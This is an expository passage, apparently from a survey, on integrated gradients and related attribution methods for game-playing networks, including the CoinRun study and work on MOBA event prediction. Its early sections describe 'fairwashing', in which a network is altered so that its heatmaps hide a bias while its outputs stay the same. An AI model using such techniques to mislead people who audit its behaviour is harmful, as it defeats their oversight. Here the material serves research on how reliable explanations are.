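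The new term is zero on all four real inputs, since either one of the squares is empty or $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. Along the path, where both inputs equal $\alpha$, its slope is $\tfrac{3}{2}\alpha^2$ for the first input and $-\tfrac{3}{2}\alpha^2$ for the second. These slopes average to 1/2 and −1/2, so the attributions become 1 and 0. Two agents built on $f$ and $\tilde f$ would play every game identically, and both heatmaps pass the completeness check, but the second makes the network appear to ignore one of the pieces.

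*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows that such alterations are possible in general. It assumes that realistic inputs form a smooth $d$-dimensional surface inside a $D$-dimensional input space, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$. Training fixes the network's outputs on the surface, and so its slopes along the surface, but not its slopes in other directions. The paper proves that for any network and any target heatmap, another network exists with the same outputs on the surface and a heatmap whose mean squared distance from the target is at most $d/D$, once the heatmaps are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The proof covers plain gradients, gradient times input and one form of relevance propagation. For integrated gradients, the paper instead gives a simpler argument about logistic regression and a set of experiments.

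In the argument about logistic regression, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds the term $1000\,(0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax})$ to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant. For a man, coded as 1, with a scaled income of 0.5, integrated gradients with a zero baseline originally gives 0.9 to gender and 0.05 to income. After the change, it gives 0.9 to gender, 200.05 to income and −200 to tax. The total is still 0.95, but gender is now too faint to see on a heatmap scaled to the largest value.

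Overlapping board planes have the same weakness. If there is one plane each for red pieces, blue pieces and empty squares, a network could include a large multiple of (red + blue + empty − 1) without changing its play, because this expression is zero for every square of a real position. With a legal empty board as the baseline, the added term gives a red piece a large positive attribution in the red plane and an equally large negative one in the empty-square plane. Summing the signed attributions across planes for each square cancels these two, but it doesn't remove the effect of the extra term in $\tilde f$, which moves credit between squares.

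Anders and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers to keep the same outputs but produce heatmaps in the shape of the number 42. This worked for all the attribution methods they tried, including integrated gradients. For that method, accuracy fell from 94.72% to 94.65% on pictures of clothing and from 92.47% to 91.62% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, so the fine-tuning only approximately preserved the classifiers' behaviour.

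*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) lists similar results for most other families of method. It reports that Dimanov and colleagues (2020) hid biases from gradient maps, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on samples around the input) and DeepShap (which passes relevance back through the layers). It also describes a search for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a photograph's label as "bird" while the remaining pixels took random values. The chosen pixels formed a bird's head that wasn't in the photograph.

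Developers of game-playing agents seldom have a motive to fake a heatmap, and these results don't show how often ordinary training produces a misleading one. But Anders and colleagues argue that training leaves the slopes away from realistic inputs essentially to chance, so a heatmap contains noise even if nobody has manipulated the network.

### Remedies for unrealistic inputs

Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of each gradient that points away from realistic inputs. They estimate the realistic directions from an image's nearest neighbours in the training set or, where the neighbours are too different, from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The corrected heatmaps of the original and altered classifiers looked alike, and attacks on the corrected heatmaps were much less successful. For CIFAR10, the estimation took about 48 hours on four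 GPUs. The exact guarantee for integrated gradients, proved only for logistic regression, requires the whole path, including the baseline, to be realistic. Board games pose a more basic problem because real positions are separate points. No small step from one leads to another, so there are no realistic directions to keep.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) mentions a defence by Dombrowski and colleagues, which replaces the network's ReLU units (the usual kind, whose output bends sharply at zero) with smooth versions. The heatmap then applies to the smoothed network, which may not play the same moves as the original.

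Other researchers change the path. Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) use the gradients to choose the path as the calculation proceeds. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) works in rounds. The first round is ordinary integrated gradients. The algorithm then picks the features with the highest attributions, records their scores and fixes those features at their actual values. Each later round repeats the process, varying only the remaining features.

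For the altered network $\tilde f$, the first round gives 1 and 0 as before, so the algorithm picks the first piece. In the second round that piece is already on the board and only the second one moves, so by completeness the second piece gets $\tilde f(1,1) - \tilde f(1,0) = 1$, where the ordinary heatmap gave it 0. If the algorithm picks one feature per round, the last score is always the network's output on the full position minus its output with that feature missing. The earlier rounds still pass through half-pieces, so the alteration still affects their scores. Axiotis and colleagues designed the method to deal with correlated features, and it doesn't keep the path realistic.

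Shapley values add each feature whole, so they avoid half-pieces. They give each piece 1/2 for both $f$ and $\tilde f$. But calculating them can also involve unrealistic boards, such as a chess position without kings. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* raises this concern about combinations of the input and the baseline that are unlike anything in the training data. Wäldchen and colleagues cite a demonstration that Shapley-based methods can be manipulated too. Their remedy is to hide part of the input during training, so that the network learns to play from incomplete information.

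### The impossibility theorem

Suppose that a value network estimates an agent's prospects from its distance $x$ to an enemy, scaled from 0 to 1, and that the agent does best at middle distance:

$$f(x) = 4x(1 - x)$$

The agent is at $x = 1$ and the baseline is $x' = 0$. The output, $4x(1-x)$, is 0 at both ends, so the attribution is 0. The slope, $4 - 8x$, falls from 4 to −4 along the path, and the positive and negative halves cancel. Yet the distance matters a great deal at the current state, where the slope is −4 and moving a little closer, to $x = 0.9$, raises the output to 0.36. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't distinguish this network from one that ignores the distance and always outputs 0, or from one that outputs $-4x(1-x)$, for which moving closer lowers the output.

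Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, turn this into a general result. Their theorem applies under the following conditions.

- The method is complete, for a baseline that is either a single input or a distribution of inputs.
- The method is linear. If the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, each feature gets what the method would give it for its own term alone.
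- The class of possible networks is moderately rich. In effect, it has to contain networks that agree at the input and on average over the baselines but behave differently in the region that the question is about. Neural networks easily satisfy this.
- The features are continuous or, if they are discrete, take more than a few values.

The conclusion concerns yes-or-no questions about how the output responds when a feature changes, such as whether moving closer to the enemy raises it. Consider any rule that reads the attribution and answers yes or no, possibly with some randomness. Let its sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among the networks for which the answer is yes, and its specificity the lowest among those for which the answer is no. Then

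$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss that ignores the attribution achieves exactly 1, so in the worst case no rule based on the attribution beats random guessing.

For a network whose output is a sum of one-feature terms, completeness and linearity force each feature's attribution to equal its term at the input minus its term at the baseline, or minus the term's average over several baselines. Two networks can have the same differences but behave in opposite ways at other inputs. A rule that uses only the attribution returns "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both networks, so it is right with probability $p$ about one and $1 - p$ about the other, and these add up to 1. The theorem still applies when the method averages over real states, because this only changes what the method subtracts.

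Attributions can still be useful for some purposes despite the theorem. For example, integrated gradients correctly shows that the output at distance 1 is the same as at distance 0. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), the preprint of the same work, points out that questions about very small changes can also be answered. The plain gradient, which doesn't satisfy completeness, can be used to answer them directly, and here it is −4.

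Features with only two values, such as the entries of a board plane, are another exception. If a square is empty in the baseline and occupied in the actual position, there is no third value to consider. If the network also just adds up the effects of separate pieces, the attribution of each piece is exactly the effect of removing it. Chess networks don't work this way, but attribution is difficult for them because of combinations of pieces, which the proof doesn't depend on.

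The result also describes the worst case over a whole class of networks, and someone who knows more about a particular network can infer more. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that, for smooth functions, any complete and linear method that gives ignored features zero produces attributions equal to the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the attributions also change only gradually with the function, the function's curvature limits the size of the remainder. In the distance example, the gradient term is −4 and the remainder is +4. If the network were nearly linear between the baseline and the input, the remainder would be small and the attribution would reveal the slope. Most networks that play games well are probably far from linear over such a distance.

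### Replies to the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then running the network repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. In the distance example, one run at $x = 0.9$ is enough to show that moving closer helps. This advice suits games particularly well because the researcher can often produce the altered state in the game itself.

A test of attributions has to match the question it is used to answer. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one stop at a time, much as a policy network chooses moves. In its deletion test, altering the single stop with the highest gradient attribution changed the decision in about half the steps. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scored within 0.02 of each other on this measure, but the methods disagreed about which family of features mattered. The test supports the claim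 that a particular stop influenced the decision, but it doesn't establish why that stop mattered.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude instead that completeness and the rule about ignored features are too restrictive. They keep only linearity and build attributions from simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With one natural choice of attributions for these functions, a feature's attribution is the network's average output when that feature stays at its actual value and the others vary evenly over their whole range. The distance example has no other features to vary, so the attribution is the output at $x = 1$, which is again 0. A feature that the network ignores gets the network's average output instead of zero, which makes the attributions awkward to read as shares. A method that gives up completeness falls outside the theorem, but it may still fail to answer the question.

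The same caution applies to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models that is neither complete nor linear in the theorem's sense. Its learned scores matter only relative to each other, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. A single feature's score therefore stays at its starting value of 0 whatever the function does, so this method too would give 0 for the distance example. It may still rank several features well, but that needs separate evidence. For strongly correlated features, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

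### Features that work together

Integrated gradients gave the same attributions for both row detectors, although one needs all three pieces and the other needs any one of them. Other attribution methods can have this problem too, even when every feature has only two values and every input is realistic. For example, a network might need two pieces to detect a threat, or either one might be enough, or each might contribute half of the output. With both pieces on the board and an empty baseline, integrated gradients gives the same attributions in all three cases.

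| Output | Integrated gradients | Output after removing one piece | Greedy PIG (first piece picked, then the other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed: $x_1 x_2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 1/2, 1 |
| Either enough: $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 0 |
| Each adds half: $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Refining the path would not help here, because any complete method that treats the two pieces alike must give each 1/2, as Shapley values do. If either piece is enough, a researcher checking what the agent relies on will see no change after removing one of them, and may conclude that the heatmap was wrong when the network had used the other piece.

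Axiotis and colleagues limit how far interactions between features can move a feature's integrated gradients attribution from its marginal gain, the change in output from adding that feature alone to the baseline. The gap is at most half of the largest total of the feature's mixed second derivatives, which measure how much the slope for one feature changes as another changes. For $x_1 x_2$, the attribution is 1/2 and the marginal gain is 0, so the gap equals the limit of 1/2. If the features don't interact, the gap is zero.

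The last column of the table shows that fixing features one at a time does reveal the difference. After the first piece is in place, the second adds everything, nothing or half. But the scores no longer add up to the output in the first two cases, and two interchangeable pieces get different scores depending on which one the algorithm picks first. Axiotis and colleagues say the method is for finding a small set of features that carries the prediction, and that it doesn't suit someone who wants equal credit for redundant features.

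One could also report a number for each pair of pieces. The interaction between two pieces is the output with both, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. It is 1 when the output requires both pieces, −1 when either is enough and 0 when each adds half. A chess position with all 32 pieces has 496 pairs, which is still manageable, but pairs may miss effects that depend on more than two pieces. The three-in-a-row detector outputs 0 for any one or two pieces, so with an empty row as the baseline, every pair has an interaction of 0 and only the full set of three shows the effect. A position with 32 pieces has 4,960 sets of three.

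That is too many numbers to read, but a researcher who suspects a particular combination needs only a few. For two pieces, four runs of the network are enough: with both, with each one alone, and with neither.

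## CoinRun: integrated gradients on a platform-game agent

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah used the hidden-layer form of integrated gradients to find out which objects matter to an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun. They also disabled two of the features they had identified from the attributions and counted how often the agent died afterwards.

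### The game and the network

The agent in CoinRun has to get past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random, so an agent can't succeed everywhere by memorising a few layouts. OpenAI released the game to measure how well agents transfer what they have learned to new situations (*Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*).

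The network takes one colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels at a time as input and has no memory. A single frame doesn't show motion, so the original version of the game, which Hilton and colleagues used, shows the agent's velocity as two grey squares in the top-left corner. The left square ranges from black when the agent moves left at full speed to white when it moves right at full speed. The right square shows vertical velocity in the same way, from black for falling to white for rising.

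The frame passes through five convolutional layers, each applying its own set of small detectors at every position. A channel is the output of one detector over all positions. Three dense layers follow, and the last has ten units, one for the value and nine for the actions. The policy and the value therefore share every layer except the last. After about 2 billion training steps, the agent failed roughly 1 level in 200.

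Hilton and colleagues designed this network to be easy to interpret. They started from a larger design, and cutting its convolutional layers from 12 to 5 helped most. This concentrated the detectors for whole objects in the third convolutional layer, instead of spreading them over several layers and mixing them with features that were harder to interpret. A network designed only to play well might be harder to interpret.

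The value output is easy to interpret because the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin. Scale the bonus to 1, and let $T$ be the number of steps the agent takes to reach the coin. Training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so the value of a state $s$ is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,0.999^{\,T} \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{the agent gets the coin}\}\right]$$

The value estimate is the agent's chance of getting the coin, discounted for delay. If the agent is certain to get the coin in 100 steps, the value is 0.905, the same as if it had a 90.5% chance of getting the coin immediately. A feature can therefore raise the value because it makes success more likely or because it shows that the end of the level is near. The estimate is also specific to this agent, so a buzzsaw that the agent always clears should barely lower it.

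### From a hidden layer to a few colours

The attributions measure how much each activation in the third convolutional layer contributes to the value the network assigns to a frame. Hilton and colleagues used a baseline with every activation in that layer set to zero, and evaluated the gradient at ten evenly spaced points on the path from the baseline to the frame's activations. Apart from numerical error, the attributions add up to the frame's value minus the value that the rest of the network computes from the baseline. Hilton and colleagues found that this baseline value was of the same order of magnitude as the average value.

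Ten points is fewer than Sundararajan, Taly and Yan usually needed to approximate the integral, although the path here crosses only the later part of the network. The zero baseline matters more than the number of points, because a detector with zero activation in the current frame gets no attribution, just as a black pixel gets none with a black baseline. The heatmap can therefore show that a visible coin raises the value, but when the value is low because no coin is in sight, the coin detector gets no attribution.

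Each frame produces more than ten thousand attributions, one for every channel at every position. To make them readable, Hilton and colleagues sampled a few thousand frames of play and arranged the attributions in a matrix $M$, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each of the 32 channels. They then approximated this matrix as

$$M \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0, \; H \ge 0$$

In this non-negative matrix factorisation, each row of $H$ is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of channels, and $W$ records how strongly each direction appears at each position. The factorisation requires non-negative numbers, so Hilton and colleagues put positive and negative attributions in separate rows and removed the minus signs from the negative ones. Most of the resulting directions were close to a single channel. The attributions can then be overlaid on the game screen, with a different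 colour for each direction.

Researchers had previously factorised activations in the same way, but attributions are the better choice here, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer has two channels and 100 positions. One channel detects platform edges and has an activation of 5 at 60 positions, but each unit of activation raises the value by only 0.001. The other detects coins and has an activation of 2 at a single position, away from any edge, but each unit raises the value by 0.05.

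| Channel | Activation where it fires | Sum of squared activations | Attribution where it fires | Sum of squared attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform edge | 5, at 60 positions | 1,500 | 0.005 | 0.0015 |
| Coin | 2, at 1 position | 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A factorisation that keeps one direction and minimises squared error keeps the channel with the larger sum of squares. That channel would be platform edges for the activations and coins for the attributions. The results on the real network were similar. When Hilton and colleagues factorised its activations into sixteen directions, the first four responded to walls, the speed squares and the left end of a platform. Factorising the attributions into four directions gave one each for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

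The directions depend on the output being explained, so a feature that affects the agent's actions but hardly changes the value could be missing from all of them.

Non-negative factorisation also depends on how the network happens to divide information among its channels. Hilton later developed a method that avoids this dependence, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) applies it to the screens of Atari games. The method looks for a projection $P$ onto a small number of directions that makes the following quantity small:

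$$\mathrm{Tr}\left((I-P)\,\Sigma\,(I-P)^\top\,\Gamma\right)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the screens, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Gamma$ is the average over screens of the gradient multiplied by its transpose. In the simplest case, where $\Sigma$ and $\Gamma$ are diagonal, the loss from leaving out a pixel is its variance times its average squared gradient. This loss is zero for a pixel that flickers without affecting the output, and for one that would affect the output but never changes. The method needs no baseline, but it measures sensitivity and doesn't divide the output among the pixels.

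The Atari paper uses the method on an agent called Wayfarer, which learns multi-step behaviours by rewarding itself for changing certain functions of the screen. In Freeway, a road-crossing game, the map for one of these functions highlighted the two slowest cars, which the agent can't influence. After training was changed to also favour information about the agent's own actions, the map highlighted the agent's vertical position instead. The maps check whether training used an intended feature, but they apply to the agent's internal rewards, not its policy or value.

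### Naming the directions

A direction in a hidden layer is a list of numbers, so researchers have to work out what it detects. For image classifiers, they often generate a picture that activates the direction as strongly as possible. On the CoinRun network, this worked only for the first layer, and deeper layers produced featureless clouds of colour. Hilton and colleagues tried shifting the image between steps, penalising extreme colours, changing the objective and retraining the network on randomly generated sprites, but none of these helped.

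*Understanding RL Vision* suggests that CoinRun may require little visual ability. A detector can recognise a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels. This works on the narrow range of frames the game produces, but the detector behaves unpredictably on arbitrary images. The directions were therefore labelled by hand, using the patches of real frames that produced the strongest responses.

Labels of this kind can be too narrow, because a direction's strongest responses may not be typical. For one direction of the CoinRun network, the patches with the strongest responses all contained buzzsaws, but during play the direction often responds to platforms without buzzsaws. A label may also be accurate in only part of the screen. The direction labelled "coin" responds to coins, but in the top-left corner it responds to a white speed square, which means that the agent is moving right at full speed.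 The coin colour in that corner of an overlay therefore doesn't indicate a coin.

### What raises and lowers the value

Coins mostly received positive attributions, while buzzsaws and enemies mostly received negative ones. The attributions were also very concentrated. In one frame that Hilton and colleagues chose as an example, ten combinations of position and direction accounted for over 80% of the total absolute attribution. This fits their suggestion that the network recognises objects from small groups of pixels.

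They used the overlay to step through some of the agent's failures. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far right, and when the buzzsaw reappeared it was too late to avoid it. In another, the platform where the agent was about to land moved below the edge of the screen, and the agent didn't go far enough to reach it. Both failures make sense for a network without memory, which can't take an object into account once it is out of view. In a third, the agent pressed down to delay a jump, stepped off a box and landed on an enemy.

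Hilton and colleagues say that they picked these cases by hand and that unlucky sampling of actions often contributed to failures. The explanations are plausible, but the overlay alone doesn't establish them. Replaying the first failure with the enemy removed, so that the buzzsaw stays visible, would directly test the explanation for that failure.

They found two misperceptions by searching for actions that turned out much better or worse than the value estimate had implied. The search works because a brief error in the value estimate makes the next action look unexpectedly good or bad. In the first case, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. If it then returned to 95%, the discounted estimate after that step was $0.999 \times 0.95 \approx 0.949$, about 0.03 below the earlier 0.98, so the agent seemed to have made a mistake. The overlay attributed the increase to a curved yellow-brown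 shape in the background, next to a wall, which the network had mistaken for a coin.

In the second case, the value fell from 94% to 85% for one step. The buzzsaw direction responded strongly to the agent, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the negative attribution fell on the agent. Neither error lasted long enough to affect play.

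The evidence is weaker for the second error. In that frame, most directions had large positive and negative attributions at the same time, which Hilton and colleagues couldn't explain. They also report that in such extreme frames, a large part of the attribution often lies outside the directions the factorisation found. If the diagnoses are right, painting over the yellow-brown curve or giving the agent another colour should return the value to normal.

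### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To test the labels more thoroughly, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights. If $v$ is the direction labelled "buzzsaw", the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes the part of any activation vector that points along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by this matrix, so that later layers no longer received anything along $v$. Because $v$ was close to a single channel, the edit was nearly the same as cutting that channel's connections to the next layer. They made a second network with the direction for left-moving enemies removed, then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed.

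| Network and game | Failures from buzzsaws | From enemies moving left | From enemies moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

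Removing the buzzsaw direction made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and left other failures nearly unchanged. Failures from right-moving enemies fell from 0.12% to 0.08%, a difference of only four levels. Removing the enemy direction did not change buzzsaw failures, so the damage depends on which direction is removed. But it raised failures from right-moving enemies from 12 levels to 97, possibly because enemies can turn around before they hit the agent.

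These results show that the policy also uses the buzzsaw direction, because the agent died much more often without it. The attributions could not show this, since they concerned only the value.

When the buzzsaws were invisible (last row of the table), the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels, 31.83 percentage points more than usual. The edit raised the rate by 12.39 points, 39% of that increase, so the edited network must still get information about buzzsaws in some other way. Repeating the procedure raised this share to about 50% at most before the agent's other skills began to get worse.

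One possible route is the direction that responds to both buzzsaws and platforms, since cutting it would probably affect how the agent handles platforms. The attributions couldn't have shown how much the agent would still detect after the edit, for the same reason they couldn't distinguish the two row detectors.

Both edits concern hazards, so they don't test what the coin direction does. In ordinary play, a coin marks the end of the level, so it helps estimate the value even if the policy ignores it. Researchers who later moved the coin found agents that ran past it to the end of the level. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in reverse-engineering neural networks, credits Hilton and colleagues with significant progress on CoinRun. It still lists building on their techniques to predict this behaviour as an open problem.

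### When a wall counts as bad news

Some attributions had the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw direction had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one at an adjacent position, although a buzzsaw's attribution should only be negative. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that attribution can be split in odd ways between features that nearly always occur together.

Their example uses the coin and the long wall that appear together at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Although their example doesn't include this case, a network that adds 2 points for the wall and nothing for the coin would do just as well in training.

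| What the network adds | Coin and wall in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin +1, wall +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Coin +3, wall −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Coin 0, wall +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

Integrated gradients would report these numbers correctly, since each network adds two terms. But the −1 for the wall in the second network doesn't mean that the network predicts a lower return near walls, because in every ordinary level the wall comes with a coin. Training determines only the sum of the two terms, so if the researcher knows that two features always occur together, the sum of their attributions is more meaningful than either one alone.

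The third network relies on a shortcut, and its attributions would reveal this because the coin would get zero attribution. Networks like the first are harder to check, because their attributions show that the coin affects the value but not whether the agent would go to a coin somewhere else. Unlike the altered functions of Anders and colleagues, whose extra terms are zero for every real input, the three networks would give different values for a coin without a wall, which a level editor can produce.

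Hilton and colleagues suggest collinearity only as a guess to explain the buzzsaw result. If neighbouring positions nearly always respond to the same buzzsaw, training would determine the sum of their effects but not how that sum is divided between them, which would explain why a positive number appears next to a negative one. Comparing frames in which only one of the two positions responds could test this.

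### More levels, clearer features

Hilton and colleagues could interpret the object detectors in the third layer, but found the layers before and after it much harder to interpret. Objects are also the level of abstraction at which CoinRun varies most, because each game level arranges them differently while the sprites and rules stay the same. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level.

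They argue for "only if" on the grounds that training a network on limited data doesn't favour general features when memorising works. They don't claim that diversity is always sufficient, because a feature must also be relevant to the task.

To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers independently rated eight features of each network, based on whether the feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The middle column below gives the share of unseen levels that each of the two networks completed.

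| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Interpretability rating, mean of four (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62%, 64% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 67%, 68% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 75%, 73% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 90%, 90% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 98%, 97% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 99%, 99% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99%, 99% | 84% (70–96%) |

All the networks completed over 99% of their training levels, but their performance on new levels differed. The ratings rose along with that performance, mostly between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels. In the network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent advanced, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. Its features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects.

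The raters often disagreed. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. Of the two networks trained on 10,000 levels, the first researcher rated one 90% and the other 53.75%, while the second researcher rated them 56.25% and 72.5%. The overall trend is larger than these differences, but the individual ratings are too noisy to locate a threshold.

Hilton and colleagues also point out that the raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the smoothness of the value curve. Rating stopped once the trend seemed clear, which could have biased the result. Hilton and colleagues call the data illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

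The rating criteria could also explain some of the link between high ratings and good performance on new levels. A feature lost marks if the network used background objects to estimate the value, because those objects shouldn't matter. But a network that has memorised its levels may use the background, and an attribution that shows this is correct. The ratings therefore measure both how readable the features are and whether the network uses the intended ones.

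No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with different numbers of levels. The closest later evidence comes from Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects up to three coloured keys in a fixed order, opens the matching locks and takes a gem. The post *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a University of Cape Town master's thesis, studies a network with five convolutional layers modelled on the CoinRun one. The Heist network was trained on an unlimited supply of generated levels, so it should have clear object features if the diversity hypothesis is right.

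In the later convolutional layers, the three keys and the gem mostly shared channels, which responded to each object at a different strength. In one test, the agent walked towards each object in turn in otherwise identical mazes. The channels' activity rose and fell in nearly the same way for all four objects, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the two layers studied, but its overall level differed between objects. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into simpler parts, showed the same pattern of shared channels.

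The network was still interpretable in other ways. Linear classifiers trained on the second convolutional layer identified the agent's current target 96.6% of the time. Channels in a later layer had strongly negative activations in the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. When the researchers set these activations to zero in three arms of a cross-shaped maze, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. Most of the results come from a single stage of training in one game, and the post doesn't present them as a test of the diversity hypothesis.

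The Heist result doesn't refute the hypothesis, which allows exceptions and doesn't require one channel per object, but it suggests a limit to the colour overlay. For the CoinRun agent, factorisation gave buzzsaws and coins different colours because separate channels detected them. In the later layers of the Heist network, factorisation might well give all the keys and the gem the same colour, even though the network distinguishes them by activation strength.

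## MOBA and StarCraft: integrated gradients on numeric game state

Hilton and colleagues had to label directions in a hidden layer by hand before they could interpret their CoinRun attributions. This step is unnecessary for models that take game statistics as input, because each attribution belongs to a named quantity, such as a hero's health or a team's gold. Two studies from 2020 apply integrated gradients to such models. One explains predictions about matches of the mobile game Honor of Kings, and the other uses attributions to train teams of units in StarCraft II.

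### Predicting events in Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), a game where two teams of heroes fight over a map defended by towers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Events In MOBA Games*, collected records of 50,278 matches, with more than 2,000 features for every second of play. The features describe the ten heroes, 22 towers, up to 27 monsters and up to 82 soldiers, along with totals such as game time and gold. The researchers trained networks to predict which team will win, which team will kill a boss monster called the Tyrant, which hero will make the next kill, and which hero will die next.

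These networks predict events in recorded matches and do not choose moves. The win predictor resembles a value network because it estimates each team's chance of winning from the game state, but the players are human.

The more accurate of the two architectures, a Transformer, predicted the winning team correctly 70.8% of the time. Five seconds before the event, it was right about the Tyrant 93.4% of the time, the next killer 23.0% and the next victim 31.9%. Twenty seconds before the event, its accuracy was 84.1% for the Tyrant, 17.9% for the killer and 14.9% for the victim. Random guessing among ten heroes would be right 10% of the time.

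Each input covers five consecutive seconds. Yang, Wang and colleagues scaled the numerical features to between 0 and 1. They turned categories, such as a hero's identity, into vectors of continuous numbers, because a path can't pass gradually from one hero to another. The baseline is all zeros, and the path has 100 points. They averaged each feature's attributions over the five seconds, then ranked the features. Averaging is reasonable because a total such as gold hardly changes in that time, so it matters little which second receives the attribution.

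The paper names gold difference and the heroes' distances from the Tyrant as critical for predicting the winner and the Tyrant's killer. For the next killer and victim, it says more features matter, including skills, levels, locations and health. It doesn't list the top features for each task.

The only attributions the paper describes in detail come from one fight over the Tyrant. The Transformer gave the red team an 86% chance of killing it, and red did. The top five features were the heroes' distances from the Tyrant (red was closer), the death of a blue hero, blue's deficits in gold and in kills, and the low level of a blue hero's strongest skill. The fact that a player would probably give the same reasons doesn't establish that the network used them. A researcher could test this by editing the input so that the dead blue hero is alive and measuring how far the predicted chance falls.

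### Rebuilding the predictions from a few features

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested the integrated gradients (IG) attributions with a measure they call Fidelity. For each game state, they kept the $k$ features with the highest attributions and set the rest to zero. They then trained a new network with the same architecture to reproduce the original network's predictions from these reduced states. Fidelity is the share of test states on which the two networks agree. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with SmoothGrad (SG), which averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the input. The results below are for the Transformer, with the last three tasks predicted five seconds ahead.

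| Task | IG, 1 feature | SG, 1 feature | IG, 10 features | SG, 10 features | IG, 100 features | SG, 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 80.0% | 62.2% | 89.1% | 87.2% | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Tyrant | 61.1% | 63.2% | 88.5% | 84.0% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Next killer | 18.4% | 17.7% | 35.7% | 17.5% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Next victim | 19.3% | 17.9% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 34.6% | 36.3% |

Integrated gradients scored higher in 22 of the 32 comparisons across both architectures and all values of $k$. But the test favours it, because zero is both the value used for masking and its baseline, so it gives any feature whose value is zero an attribution of zero. SmoothGrad doesn't multiply by the feature's value, so it can select a feature that is zero, and keeping only that feature gives the new network only zeros.

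The selection can also reveal the original network's prediction. Suppose an attribution method keeps one of blue's statistics whenever the original network favours blue, and one of red's whenever it favours red. The new network could then copy the prediction by checking which entry is nonzero, without using the statistic's value. Yang, Wang and colleagues compared the two attribution methods only with each other. Keeping the same feature, such as the gold difference, in every state would be a useful comparison because the choice couldn't reveal the prediction.

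Even without this leak, Fidelity would measure whether the selected features contain enough information to reproduce the predictions, but the original network may get the same information from other features.

### Statistics that rise and fall together

Game statistics are strongly correlated. Guan and Tung (2026), in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, found that the final leads in gold, kills and towers had correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 with each other across 5,135 professional games of League of Legends, another MOBA. The correlations may be weaker in the middle of a match, when the Honor of Kings networks make most of their predictions. But if they are similar, a network trained only on kills could reproduce most predictions of a network that uses only gold.

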